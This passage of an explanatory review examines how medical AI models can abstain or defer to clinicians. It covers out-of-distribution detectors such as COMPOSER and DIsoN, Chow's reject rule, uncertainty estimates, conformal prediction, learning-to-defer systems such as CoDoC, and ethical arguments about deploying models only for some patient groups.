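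The threshold also depends on which data the developers treat as familiar. If a new hospital's ordinary patients differ from the developers' patients, the detector may reject far more than 5% of them. That could be a useful warning or a nuisance, depending on whether the model performs worse on those patients.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can decline to answer

The most complete clinical example is COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it makes a new prediction every hour from 40 items in the patient's record, including vital signs, blood results and age. The aim is to predict sepsis at least 4 hours before clinicians suspect an infection.

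The program first gives older measurements less weight. Each value's weight falls from 1 towards 0 in the hours after staff measure it, at a rate the model learns separately for each type of measurement. The weighting reflects how recent a result is, but makes it harder for the model to use the frequency of testing as a clue. Doctors test sicker patients more often, but testing frequency also depends on the hospital, so a model that relied on it might fail elsewhere. A small network then condenses the weighted values into a feature vector.

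Next, COMPOSER compares this vector with two stored collections of past examples, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. Shashikumar and colleagues call these trust sets. The comparison borrows a ranking test from conformal prediction, a method better known for producing sets of possible answers. For each example *i* in a collection of *M*, with the new patient added, the program calculates how atypical its vector $H_i$ is:

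$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\,\lVert H_j \rVert}$$

Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. An example that resembles few of the others therefore gets a high $\eta$. The program then counts how many stored examples are at least as atypical as the new patient:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of stored examples with } \eta_i \ge \eta_{\text{new}}}{M}$$

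Suppose each collection holds 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples are at least as atypical as the new patient, *p* is 0.03, which is below the cut-off of 0.05, so the patient doesn't match that collection. If 80 of the examples without sepsis are at least as atypical, *p* is 0.08, and the patient matches that collection. COMPOSER withholds its prediction and labels the hour "indeterminate" only when the patient matches neither collection.

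The researchers chose the stored examples by how much data was missing and how accurate the model had been, and tuned the selection to avoid overlooking sepsis. COMPOSER therefore checks whether a patient resembles those on whom the model did well, which is closer to what a clinician wants to know than whether the patient resembles the training data as a whole.

Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from the University of California San Diego and Emory University. There were six cohorts, three from intensive care and three from emergency departments. COMPOSER rejected these shares of the hourly predictions:

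| | Hours without sepsis | Hours labelled as sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Coverage, counted in hours rather than patients, was therefore between 75% and 86%. Rejection is more serious when the patient has sepsis, and COMPOSER rejected sepsis hours about half as often. Because it runs again every hour, one rejection matters less than it would for a single scan. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all of their sepsis hours rejected.

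At Emory, whose data was not used in training, the false alarm rate in intensive care was 0.043 per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network, a reduction of 85.5%. In a 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency department, the rate was 0.038 instead of 0.172, a reduction of 77.9%. These reductions would make a large difference to the nurses who have to respond.

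It isn't clear how much of this came from rejecting unfamiliar patients. The ordinary network lacked both the trust sets and the weighting of old measurements, and the researchers didn't report results with only one of them removed. In intensive care, the share of alarms that were correct also hardly changed, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If alarms were counted the same way for this share and for the reduction in false alarms, correct alarms must have fallen almost as steeply as false ones. Yet COMPOSER raised at least one alarm in the sepsis period for 91% of the patients with sepsis in that cohort. The counting methods may have differed, but the reduction in false alarms is weaker evidence for detectors than it first appears.

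Shashikumar and colleagues also admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score, since neither triggers an alarm. They suggest splitting the label into types, so that too much missing data, for example, might prompt a recommendation to order more blood tests. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate results each week or month and updating the model if it rises. Tracking seems especially useful because it could warn a hospital that its patients or data have changed long before anyone knows the outcomes. COMPOSER later went into use, and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* links its introduction in two emergency departments to fewer deaths from sepsis.

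### Newer detectors for medical images

Recent work mostly tries to improve detection of near-OOD inputs, which differ only slightly from the training data, such as a scan showing another disease in the same organ. Far-OOD inputs, such as a scan of a different organ, are easier to detect. Four new methods take different approaches to near-OOD detection.

DIsoN, from Wagner and colleagues, compares a new scan with the original training data without moving either. It trains a small network to tell the new scan apart from the training scans and counts how many rounds of training this takes. An unusual scan is easy to separate, so a low count means unfamiliar data. The hospital trains on its scan, the developer trains on the original data, and they exchange only the network's parameters. In the best version, the developer uses only training scans with the diagnosis that the model gave the new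 scan.

The researchers tested DIsoN on 12 tasks in four types of imaging. Three involved objects or marks that were absent from the training images: rulers in skin photographs, pacemakers in chest X-rays and text on breast ultrasounds. DIsoN's average AUROC on these three was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method, 0.63 for the Mahalanobis method and 0.60 for maximum softmax. But its average FPR95 was 56%, so it still missed more than half of the unfamiliar images. On tissue images, its AUROC was 0.98 for completely different medical applications but only 0.69 for moderate changes in equipment, staining or cancer type. DIsoN also takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per scan, which is fine for a routine X-ray but slow for an emergency.

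Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan complain that many existing detectors flag any deviation from the training data, whether or not it matters to the task. Their own detector works with software that outlines lung tumours, and it examines only the areas around what the software has marked as a tumour. When the software receives a scan of someone without lung cancer, it usually marks something anyway, and the features of that area help to identify the scan as unfamiliar. A random forest, which averages the results of many simple decision trees, then classifies the scan as familiar or not.

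Unlike most detectors, the forest learns from examples of unfamiliar scans as well as familiar ones, though 20 of each are enough for fairly good results. In a study of 2,232 CT scans, its AUROC was 0.96 for patients with blood clots in the lungs and 0.93 for patients tested for COVID-19 who didn't have it. The Mahalanobis method reached 0.87 and 0.85 using features from the same network. Both methods were nearly perfect on scans of kidney cancer and healthy abdomens, so the unfamiliar examples helped mainly with the harder cases.

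Needing examples of unfamiliar scans is a weakness, since a detector is meant to catch what nobody expected. The researchers therefore tested a combined version of the detector on two kinds of patient it had never seen. Its AUROC was 0.95 for people with COVID-19, compared with 0.71 for the Mahalanobis method, and 0.97 for people with breast cancer. It did much worse when the software had marked only a small area, missing 69% of the scans with blood clots. When the researchers left one group of image-processing settings out of its training, it also wrongly rejected 43% of ordinary lung cancer scans made with those settings. A change of settings at a hospital could therefore cause many unnecessary deferrals.

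Kahya and colleagues built ZIO for tissue slides. It needs no training of its own and relies on an existing model that places images and written descriptions in the same mathematical space, where a picture of a tumour lies close to its name. For each diagnosis the software covers, ZIO averages the positions of one example slide and the written name. It then scores a new slide by its similarity to the closest average. Because it needs only one slide per diagnosis, the method suits rare diseases, for which there may be too little data to train a detector.

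Kahya and colleagues tested it on more than 14,700 slides from five collections and compared it with 40 other detectors. When used with software that distinguishes two common lung cancers, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 on breast, colon and pancreatic cancers, which can look almost identical to one of those two under a microscope. It scored over 0.97 on lung tissue without cancer. Its weakest lung result, by a clear margin, was 0.87 on rare lung cancers, where the next-best detector reached 0.80. A wrong answer from the software would matter most for patients such as these, because the software can only name one of the two common cancers.

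Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, bring doctors into the process, as Goetz and colleagues recommend. Their system can sit on top of any detector. As patients arrive, it keeps re-estimating where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar lies, and it asks a doctor to review some of those just on the familiar side, up to 5% of all cases. The researchers chose that side because the worst error is to let an unfamiliar patient through. The system stores each reviewed case and adjusts the scores of later patients:

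$$s_{\text{final}} = s + \beta(\delta + H)$$

Here *s* is the detector's original score. The term $\delta$ is the patient's similarity to the closest case confirmed as familiar, minus the similarity to the closest case confirmed as unfamiliar. *H* adds a further 1 or −1 when the patient closely matches a confirmed case, and $\beta$ scales the whole adjustment.

On four sets of skin and tissue images, CHILD reduced the average FPR95 of a strong existing detector from 73% to 60% and raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82. Nearly all the improvement in FPR95 came from two of the four sets. On one set of tissue images it fell from 51% to 22%, while on another it fell only from 78% to 77%. The researchers used the datasets' own labels in place of doctors' answers, which assumes that doctors are always right and always reply before the next patient arrives.

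None of these scores gives a patient a plain reason the way a written rule can. "Your squared distance was 40 and the limit is 5.99" doesn't explain what is unusual about the patient's data, and staff can't easily tell from it whether to repeat the scan, correct the record or look for a rare disease. Some researchers are working on clearer explanations. Graham and colleagues' density model can map the parts of a scan to which it assigns a low probability, such as a missing section of the brain. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, break a model's internal numbers down into more meaningful features, then alter these and check whether the prediction stays stable. The aim is to show staff which concepts led to a flag.

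## The case for letting the model abstain when unsure

The case for abstention is that a selection rule should depend only on how likely a particular prediction is to be wrong, and not on who the patient is or how familiar the data look. A dermatologist who can't tell whether a mole is a melanoma asks a colleague or sends a sample to the laboratory. The mole may not be unusual. Borderline moles are common, so a large training set contains many of them, and an out-of-distribution detector would pass the image on to a model that can do little better than guess. A detector can also make the opposite mistake and defer a patient whose scan looks odd but whose diagnosis is obvious.

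In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that a medical model should be able to answer "I don't know", because doctors already seek second opinions on difficult cases. When the model abstains, staff could bring in another expert or collect more data. The paper notes that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of rejection, or withholding an answer. Novelty rejection is what out-of-distribution detectors do, and ambiguity rejection is for cases where the model cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart. The paper notes that a filter separate from the model can usually do only novelty rejection, because it has no information about where the model makes mistakes.

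### Chow's rule

The mathematics is older than most medical AI. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Chow's rule puts a cost on each kind of error and a cost on declining, and abstains when the expected cost of the best available answer is higher than the cost of declining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write it like this:

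$$r(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, \hat y), \qquad \text{abstain if } r(x) > \varepsilon$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of diagnosis *y* given the patient's data *x*, $\ell(y, \hat y)$ is the loss from answering $\hat y$ when the truth is *y*, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss from deferring. In medicine, $\varepsilon$ has to include the clinician's time, the patient's wait and the chance that the clinician is wrong too.

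If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every deferral a penalty of 0.2, the rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) is that the model answers "disease" when the probability of disease is above 80%, answers "no disease" when it is below 20%, and abstains in between.

In medicine, the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that missing a cancer does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that deferral does 0.3 times as much. If the probability of cancer is *p*, clearing the patient has an expected harm of 50*p* and raising the alarm has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Both are above 0.3 when *p* is between 0.6% and 70%, so the model should abstain in that range. A patient with a 5% chance of cancer should therefore be seen by a clinician, even though most people would call a 95% chance of being healthy fairly certain. A hospital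 that deferred only the patients closest to 50% would fail to defer patients like this one.

Few hospitals could quantify these costs. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The hospital can set a maximum error rate and use the model for as many patients as possible, or it can set the share of patients the model should handle and minimise the errors among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which ranks patients by the expected cost of an error and has the model abstain above a cutoff. An uncertainty estimate therefore only has to rank patients correctly.

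Chow's original rule also needs accurate probabilities, because it compares the estimated loss from an error with a fixed threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In medicine, that could mean one threshold for telling patients they are healthy and another for telling them they are ill.

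### How to estimate uncertainty

The easiest estimate of a model's uncertainty is the probability it outputs. With two possible diagnoses, a value near 50% means the model is unsure and a value near 0% or 100% means it is confident. This estimate is useful only if the model is well calibrated.

Developers can often improve calibration after training by dividing the logits by a number *T* chosen on held-back patients. For example, logits of 10 and 6 give a top probability of 98.2%, which falls to 88.1% with *T* = 2. When there are only two diagnoses, the correction leaves the patients in the same order of certainty, so it makes no difference to a hospital that defers the least certain fifth. It does help a hospital that uses Chow's rule with fixed costs.

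A single probability also doesn't show how much it would change if the model were trained on a different sample of patients. Kompa and colleagues demonstrated this by retraining a simple heart disease model on 1,000 random resamplings of the same records. Two patients had fairly similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. The researchers suggest getting more information about the patient whose estimates varied more before making a decision.

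Retraining a large neural network 1,000 times takes too much computing, so developers use methods that need less. In a deep ensemble, they train a few networks on the same data from different random starting points, average the predictions and treat disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computing as one.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The software runs it many times for each patient, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time. If the answer swings between "benign" and "malignant" across runs, a clinician should review the case.

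Both methods approximate a Bayesian calculation, which averages over every possible setting *W* of the network's internal numbers, weighted by how plausible each setting is given the training data *D*:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\,p(W \mid D)\,dW \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, W_m)$$

The integral is too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so the software averages over *M* samples. Kompa and colleagues also describe variational inference, which replaces the true weighting with a simpler one. This method is known to understate the spread, and in a benchmark they cite, it gave good uncertainty estimates only on simple datasets.

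### Ignorance and ambiguity

A model can be unsure because its training data included too few similar patients, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. It can also be unsure because some patients with identical data have the disease and others don't, which they call aleatoric uncertainty.

They usually measure total uncertainty by entropy. Dong (2026), in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, gives the formula:

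$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy of two diagnoses is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each of them 50%. For an ensemble of *M* networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the total splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{inherent in the case}} + \underbrace{I(y; W \mid x, D)}_{\text{from ignorance}}$$

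The last term is the mutual information between the diagnosis and the network's parameters. It measures how much, on average, knowing the correct parameters would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis.

Suppose ten networks each give one patient a 50% chance of cancer. The total uncertainty and the networks' average entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. For another patient, five networks give 99% and five give 1%. The average prediction is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The networks agree that the first patient is a borderline case, but they disagree about the second because the training data did not determine the answer.

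More training data of the same kind would probably help with patients like the second, but not the first. Another test might help with the first, since a case can be ambiguous simply because the model lacks a relevant measurement, as Hendrickx and colleagues note. The distinction matters less for the immediate decision, because both patients should see a clinician. *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts*, a 2026 study, compared deferring cases based on each type of uncertainty with deferring them based on the sum, which gave the most consistent trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

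Dong warns that an overconfident model can have low entropy and still be wrong. Ensembles have the same weakness. If all ten networks picked up the same accidental pattern from the training data, they would agree and the mutual information would be close to zero.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Two numbers describe how well abstention works: coverage, and selective risk, which is the error rate among the patients for whom the hospital uses the model's answer:

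$$ \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{errors among patients answered}}{\text{patients answered}}$$

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 patients, an error rate of 10%. The hospital defers the 200 patients with the highest uncertainty, who account for 60 of the errors. That leaves 40 errors in 800 patients, so selective risk is 5% at 80% coverage. Deferring 200 patients at random would have removed about 20 errors and left the rate at 10%.

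Researchers repeat this calculation for every threshold and plot selective risk against coverage. With a good uncertainty estimate, the error rate falls steeply as the model defers the first patients. With a perfect estimate, it would reach zero after the model deferred only the 100 patients whose predictions were wrong. In the example, the hospital also sent clinicians 140 patients whose predictions were correct.

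The curve doesn't show what happens to the deferred patients. If clinicians are wrong about 10% of the 200, they make 20 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 60. If these cases are so hard that clinicians are wrong about 30% of them, they make 60 errors and the total stays at 100. A fall in selective risk alone is therefore weak evidence that patients benefit.

Three 2026 studies show how well the ranking can work when the test data resemble the training data. Dong used entropy to choose which cases a model should defer when sorting breast cancers into five molecular subtypes from gene activity and related measurements. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* used an ensemble on close-up photographs of skin, and *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* combined confidence and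 entropy. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Task | Coverage | Accuracy on patients or images answered | Share of all errors deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 100% | 78.7% | – |
| | 70% | 88.6% | 63% |
| | 50% | 93.9% | 86% |
| | 30% | 96.2% | 95% |
| Skin cancer | 100% | 89.7% | – |
| | 90% | 93.2% | 41% |
| | 80% | 95.1% | 62% |
| Brain tumour | 100% | 96.6% | – |
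| | 98.2% | 97.8% | 35% |

The skin cancer result at 80% coverage nearly matches the invented example above, so that example is realistic for familiar data. The model still made some mistakes with high confidence, and the researchers say that any clinic would need to set its own thresholds.

Dong's test set had only 263 patients, which leaves about 79 patients and three errors at 30% coverage. The breast cancer model was also badly calibrated, with an average gap of about 17 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Deferral still worked because the model tended to be more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones.

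The brain tumour result looks the most impressive, since about two-thirds of the withheld predictions were wrong. But it is also the least certain, because the researchers tested only one pair of thresholds and had not documented which images they used to choose them. They therefore do not claim that the method would work as well elsewhere.

High accuracy can also hide missed disease. Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, tested a system for urgent head CT on 1,000 consecutive scans at a Boston hospital. Four networks together gave each slice of a scan a probability of bleeding. A scan counted as high-risk if at least three slices reached 90%, and as low-risk if no more than one slice reached 60%. The system gave no prediction for all other scans.

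The system gave a prediction for 83% of the scans. It classified 103 as high-risk, and 94 of these (91%) showed bleeding or another urgent abnormality. Of the 729 it classified as low-risk, 94% had neither, but 43 had an urgent abnormality, mostly small bleeds. The system therefore missed 31% of the urgent findings among the scans it was confident enough to classify. About 54 of the 168 scans without a prediction, or roughly one in three, were also urgent, so somebody would need to read those 168 quickly.

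### Conformal prediction

An entropy threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction provides a related guarantee by replacing the single answer with a set of possible answers, built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

The method needs a trained model and a group of calibration patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developers did not use in training. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, it works like this:

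1. For each calibration patient, take the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means the model was badly surprised.
2. Put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis, and keep each diagnosis that scores 0.75 or less. These are the diagnoses to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%.

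Suppose the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives a patient a 55% chance of melanoma, a 35% chance of a harmless mole and a 10% chance of something else, the set contains melanoma and harmless mole. These need different treatment, so the hospital defers to a dermatologist. If the model gives another patient a 92% chance of a harmless mole, the set has one member and the hospital can use the answer. The set can also be empty, for instance when the model spreads its probability evenly over five diagnoses and each gets 20%. That patient should see a clinician too.

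The reason for the 90th score is a matter of counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the true diagnosis is in the set. In general, with *n* calibration patients and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the method takes the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and then

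$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a poor model produces larger sets, but it requires new patients to resemble the calibration patients. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all patients, and Kompa and colleagues stress that no method can guarantee the same rate for each individual without further assumptions. They compare this to the difference between quoting the average survival for a type of cancer and predicting how long one patient will live.

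The promised error rate holds up well on familiar data. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a 2025 study of multiple sclerosis, used 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients for calibration, and the error rate on the test data closely matched the rate the researchers chose.

The promise is easy to misread, however, because asking for more confidence means more deferrals. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, predicted whether intensive care patients with sepsis would die in hospital. Their method uses a ranking test like the one in COMPOSER, the sepsis model that can decline to answer, and keeps an outcome if its *p*-value is above the permitted error rate. In one example, the *p*-value is 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. At 95% confidence the permitted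 error rate is 0.05, so the model keeps both outcomes and a clinician reviews the case. At 85% the rate is 0.15, so the model keeps only survival and predicts it.

Yang and colleagues tested the method at 90% confidence on 4,187 patients. It flagged 1,229 of them (29.4%) for review and was wrong about 438 (10.5%), close to the permitted 10%. But the sets for flagged patients contained both survival and death and so couldn't be wrong, which means all the errors fell among the 2,958 patients who were not flagged. The error rate among those patients, the selective risk, was 14.8%. A hospital would therefore have been mistaken to take "90% confidence" to mean that nine in ten of the answers it used would be right.

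Yang and colleagues compare their result with an error rate of 34.6% for the same model without conformal prediction. This comparison makes the method look better than it should, because only 16.5% of the patients in the database died. Predicting survival for everyone would have produced fewer than half as many errors, although it would have missed every death. A better argument for their version of conformal prediction is that it controls the error rate separately for patients who died and patients who survived, so it can't reach its target by neglecting the smaller group.

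Sets can also be larger than they need to be. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a 2026 study of abnormal cervical cells, compared conformal sets with the labels that several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often also included unlikely ones. If a hospital defers every case whose set has more than one class, adding an unlikely class to a set that held only the correct one causes an unnecessary referral.

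### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives deferral one fixed cost, as though clinicians were equally good at every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption and estimates the clinician's chance of error as well as the model's. In its simplest form, with *c* as the cost of a clinician's time, the rule is

$$\text{defer if } P(\text{model wrong} \mid x) > P(\text{clinician wrong} \mid x) + c$$

Suppose *c* is 0.02. If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a patient and the clinician has a 35% chance, the rule uses the model's answer, although most uncertainty thresholds would defer to the clinician. If the chances are 8% and 1%, the rule defers, although the model's confidence is fairly high. To learn such a rule, developers need past cases for which they know the model's answer, the clinician's answer and the truth. Some methods train the model and the rule together. Others leave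 the model unchanged, which suits hospitals that buy commercial software they can't alter.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested the idea in breast cancer and tuberculosis screening, with AI systems from several developers. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023. They named their system CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). They credit an earlier study of German breast screening with showing that deferral was promising, but it covered only one AI tool in one clinical workflow.

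CoDoC never sees the image. It receives only the diagnostic AI's score *z* and decides whether to use the AI's answer or pass the case to clinicians, who read it without AI. The aim is to maximise a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. When the score is so low that the AI would clear a woman after a mammogram, the best rule reduces to

$$\text{defer if } \lambda\, p(z, \text{reader recalls} \mid \text{cancer}) > (1-\lambda)\, p(z, \text{reader recalls} \mid \text{no cancer})$$

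The left side represents the cancers that a human reader would catch at that score, and the right side represents the false alarms the reader would cause. A mirror-image rule applies when the AI would recall the woman. CoDoC estimates these quantities from past cases and smooths them, because cancers are rare and the raw counts fluctuate. Smoothing helped when there were few past cases but made almost no difference when there were many.

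The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. English screening normally uses two readers, with a third opinion if needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two-reader deferral, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
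| CoDoC with two-reader deferral, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

When set to favor specificity, CoDoC found as many cancers as the two readers, with fewer false positives, and reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%, which would still be a large improvement.

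The other setting would find about 14 more cancers among the 414, but it would also recall about 250 more healthy women because its specificity is lower. Dvijotham and colleagues count this specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. With a false-alarm rate of about 4%, false alarms could more than double and still be within that margin.

CoDoC also deferred women over 70 more often, although it had no information about age. The AI had lower specificity than the human reader in this age group. This is some of the best evidence for selecting patients by uncertainty, because nobody had to identify the group in advance.

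The team also tried CoDoC with another developer's AI on 7,074 American breast examinations. Sensitivity was 96.7%, the same as the radiologists', while specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% with about half as many human readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than three points.

The tuberculosis results show that deferral helps little when the AI is much more accurate than the clinicians. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, with half kept as test data, to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC raised the specificity of three commercial AI products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and sent between a quarter and a third of the X-rays to radiologists. It didn't improve the two best products. The researchers then gave CoDoC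 an unfair advantage by training it on the test data and allowing up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral, but this gained almost nothing. Radiologists were much less accurate than these two products, and there was no range of scores in which asking them would have helped much.

All these results are simulations based on readings that clinicians had already made. They assume that clinicians would read a case just as well after an AI had abstained. But *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites evidence that clinicians who are told the AI abstained miss more diagnoses than clinicians with no AI.

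Later research has mostly studied what else a deferral rule could take into account. *DeferredSeg* (2026) extends the idea to software that outlines organs and can call on several experts. On one collection of eye images, the overlap with the correct outline rose from 96.8% to 97.4% with one expert and to 97.2% with three. Adding experts did not always help, because the benefit depended on whether their strengths complemented each other.

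Developers can also prompt a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in words, to include a confidence estimate in its answer. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) compares nine ways to estimate confidence, including this one, in five such models. The methods differed most in the high-confidence range, where a clinician would be most inclined to act on the answer.

Most research on learning to defer simulates the clinicians' answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real answers from radiologists who had read 324 chest X-rays with and without AI help. Averaged over 14 possible findings, accuracy was 92.0% for the AI, 91.9% for radiologists alone and 92.3% for radiologists with AI help. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, achieved 92.0%, no better than using the AI for everything.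 The researchers suspect it had too little data to learn useful distinctions.

They then added a third option, deferring to a radiologist who is also shown the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. This version also did best on two larger collections, though there the researchers had to simulate the AI's answers and the effect of its help.

The rule needed surprisingly little information. A version given only the type of finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, also reached 97.5%, and adding the image did not improve it. The rule had apparently learned which reader to use for each finding, and did not need to assess the difficulty of individual X-rays. The study pooled the radiologists' answers into one average reader, so it can't show whether a rule could also learn the strengths of individual doctors.

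## The case against leaving any patients out

Written exclusions, detectors and abstention all leave some patients without the AI. Critics argue that developers would do better to hold the model back until it works for everyone, adjust it for the groups it serves badly, or give it to everyone and report its accuracy for each group.

### Waiting until the model works for everyone

One argument for delay is that releasing a model for only some patients could first benefit those who are already better off. Doctors tend to diagnose melanoma later in dark-skinned patients, whose outcomes are worse, so a model released only for light skin would widen the gap. Vandersluis and Savulescu raise this objection themselves and answer it in steps.

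Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that if no group may benefit before another, women should have gone without the Cambridge breast cancer model until there was one for men. A critic could object only when the group left out has a history of injustice. But men of African descent are such a group, and they are more likely than white men to get breast cancer, so women would still have to wait. The critic could then compare whole groups and say that women may benefit before men, because women are generally worse off, but light-skinned patients may not benefit before dark-skinned ones. Vandersluis and Savulescu agree with the critic that the worse-off group should have priority in both cases, but disagree about how much priority it should have.

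Vandersluis and Savulescu's answer relies on the levelling-down objection, a standard argument against strict equality. Levelling down makes people more equal by taking something from the better-off without giving anything to the worse-off. The philosopher Derek Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small one to worse-off people. Vandersluis and Savulescu place this view between that of the philosopher Larry Temkin, who they think can give the worse-off too much priority, and that of the utilitarian John Harsanyi, who can give them too little. This is slightly unfair to Temkin, who argues that levelling down is better in one respect, not that it is better overall.

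*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) offers developers two goals. The egalitarian goal is the smallest gap between groups, and the maximin goal is the best result for the worst-served group. Suppose one version of a model is wrong about 10% of one group and 15% of another, and a second version is wrong about 16% of both. A developer following the egalitarian goal would choose the second version, although it is worse for both groups, while one following the maximin goal would choose the first.

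The Priority View can be written as a simple comparison. Say the model would bring a benefit of *B* a year to the majority and *b* a year to the minority, and each unit of benefit to the minority counts *w* times as much. Under delay, everybody waits *D* years. Under selective deployment, the majority has the model at once and the minority waits *S* years. Delay is better only if

$$w\,b\,(S-D) > B\,D$$

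If the minority would wait just as long either way, *S* equals *D* and the left side is zero, so no amount of priority can justify the delay. This is the strongest form of the levelling-down reply. But if a majority version makes the company slower to build one for everyone else, *S* is larger than *D* and the minority is worse off.

Vandersluis and Savulescu report about 30 light-skinned melanoma patients for every dark-skinned one. Suppose that every patient would benefit equally, that delaying release would make everyone wait 3 years, and that a partial release would make dark-skinned patients wait 10. Delay is then better only if a benefit to a dark-skinned patient counts about 13 times as much as the same benefit to a light-skinned one. For a disease with four majority patients for every minority patient, it would only have to count 1.7 times as much, which many people would accept.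 These waiting times are invented, but the comparison shows why it matters that Vandersluis and Savulescu limit their argument to diseases that are rare in the excluded group.

The incentive problem is therefore the better argument for delay. Vandersluis and Savulescu would leave that problem to regulators, but they also suggest that excluded patients could gain from being included later, because they would avoid the faults of the first release and because success with other patients might make it more urgent to collect their data. Vandersluis and Savulescu give no figures for either effect, and a company already selling to most of the market could just as easily lose interest in the excluded patients.

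Another objection is that selective deployment is like turning people away from an emergency room because of their race. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a hospital can open its emergency room to everyone by changing a policy, but changing a policy can't produce an accurate melanoma model when the data for it don't exist. They admit that the distinction is imperfect, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to reach those patients.

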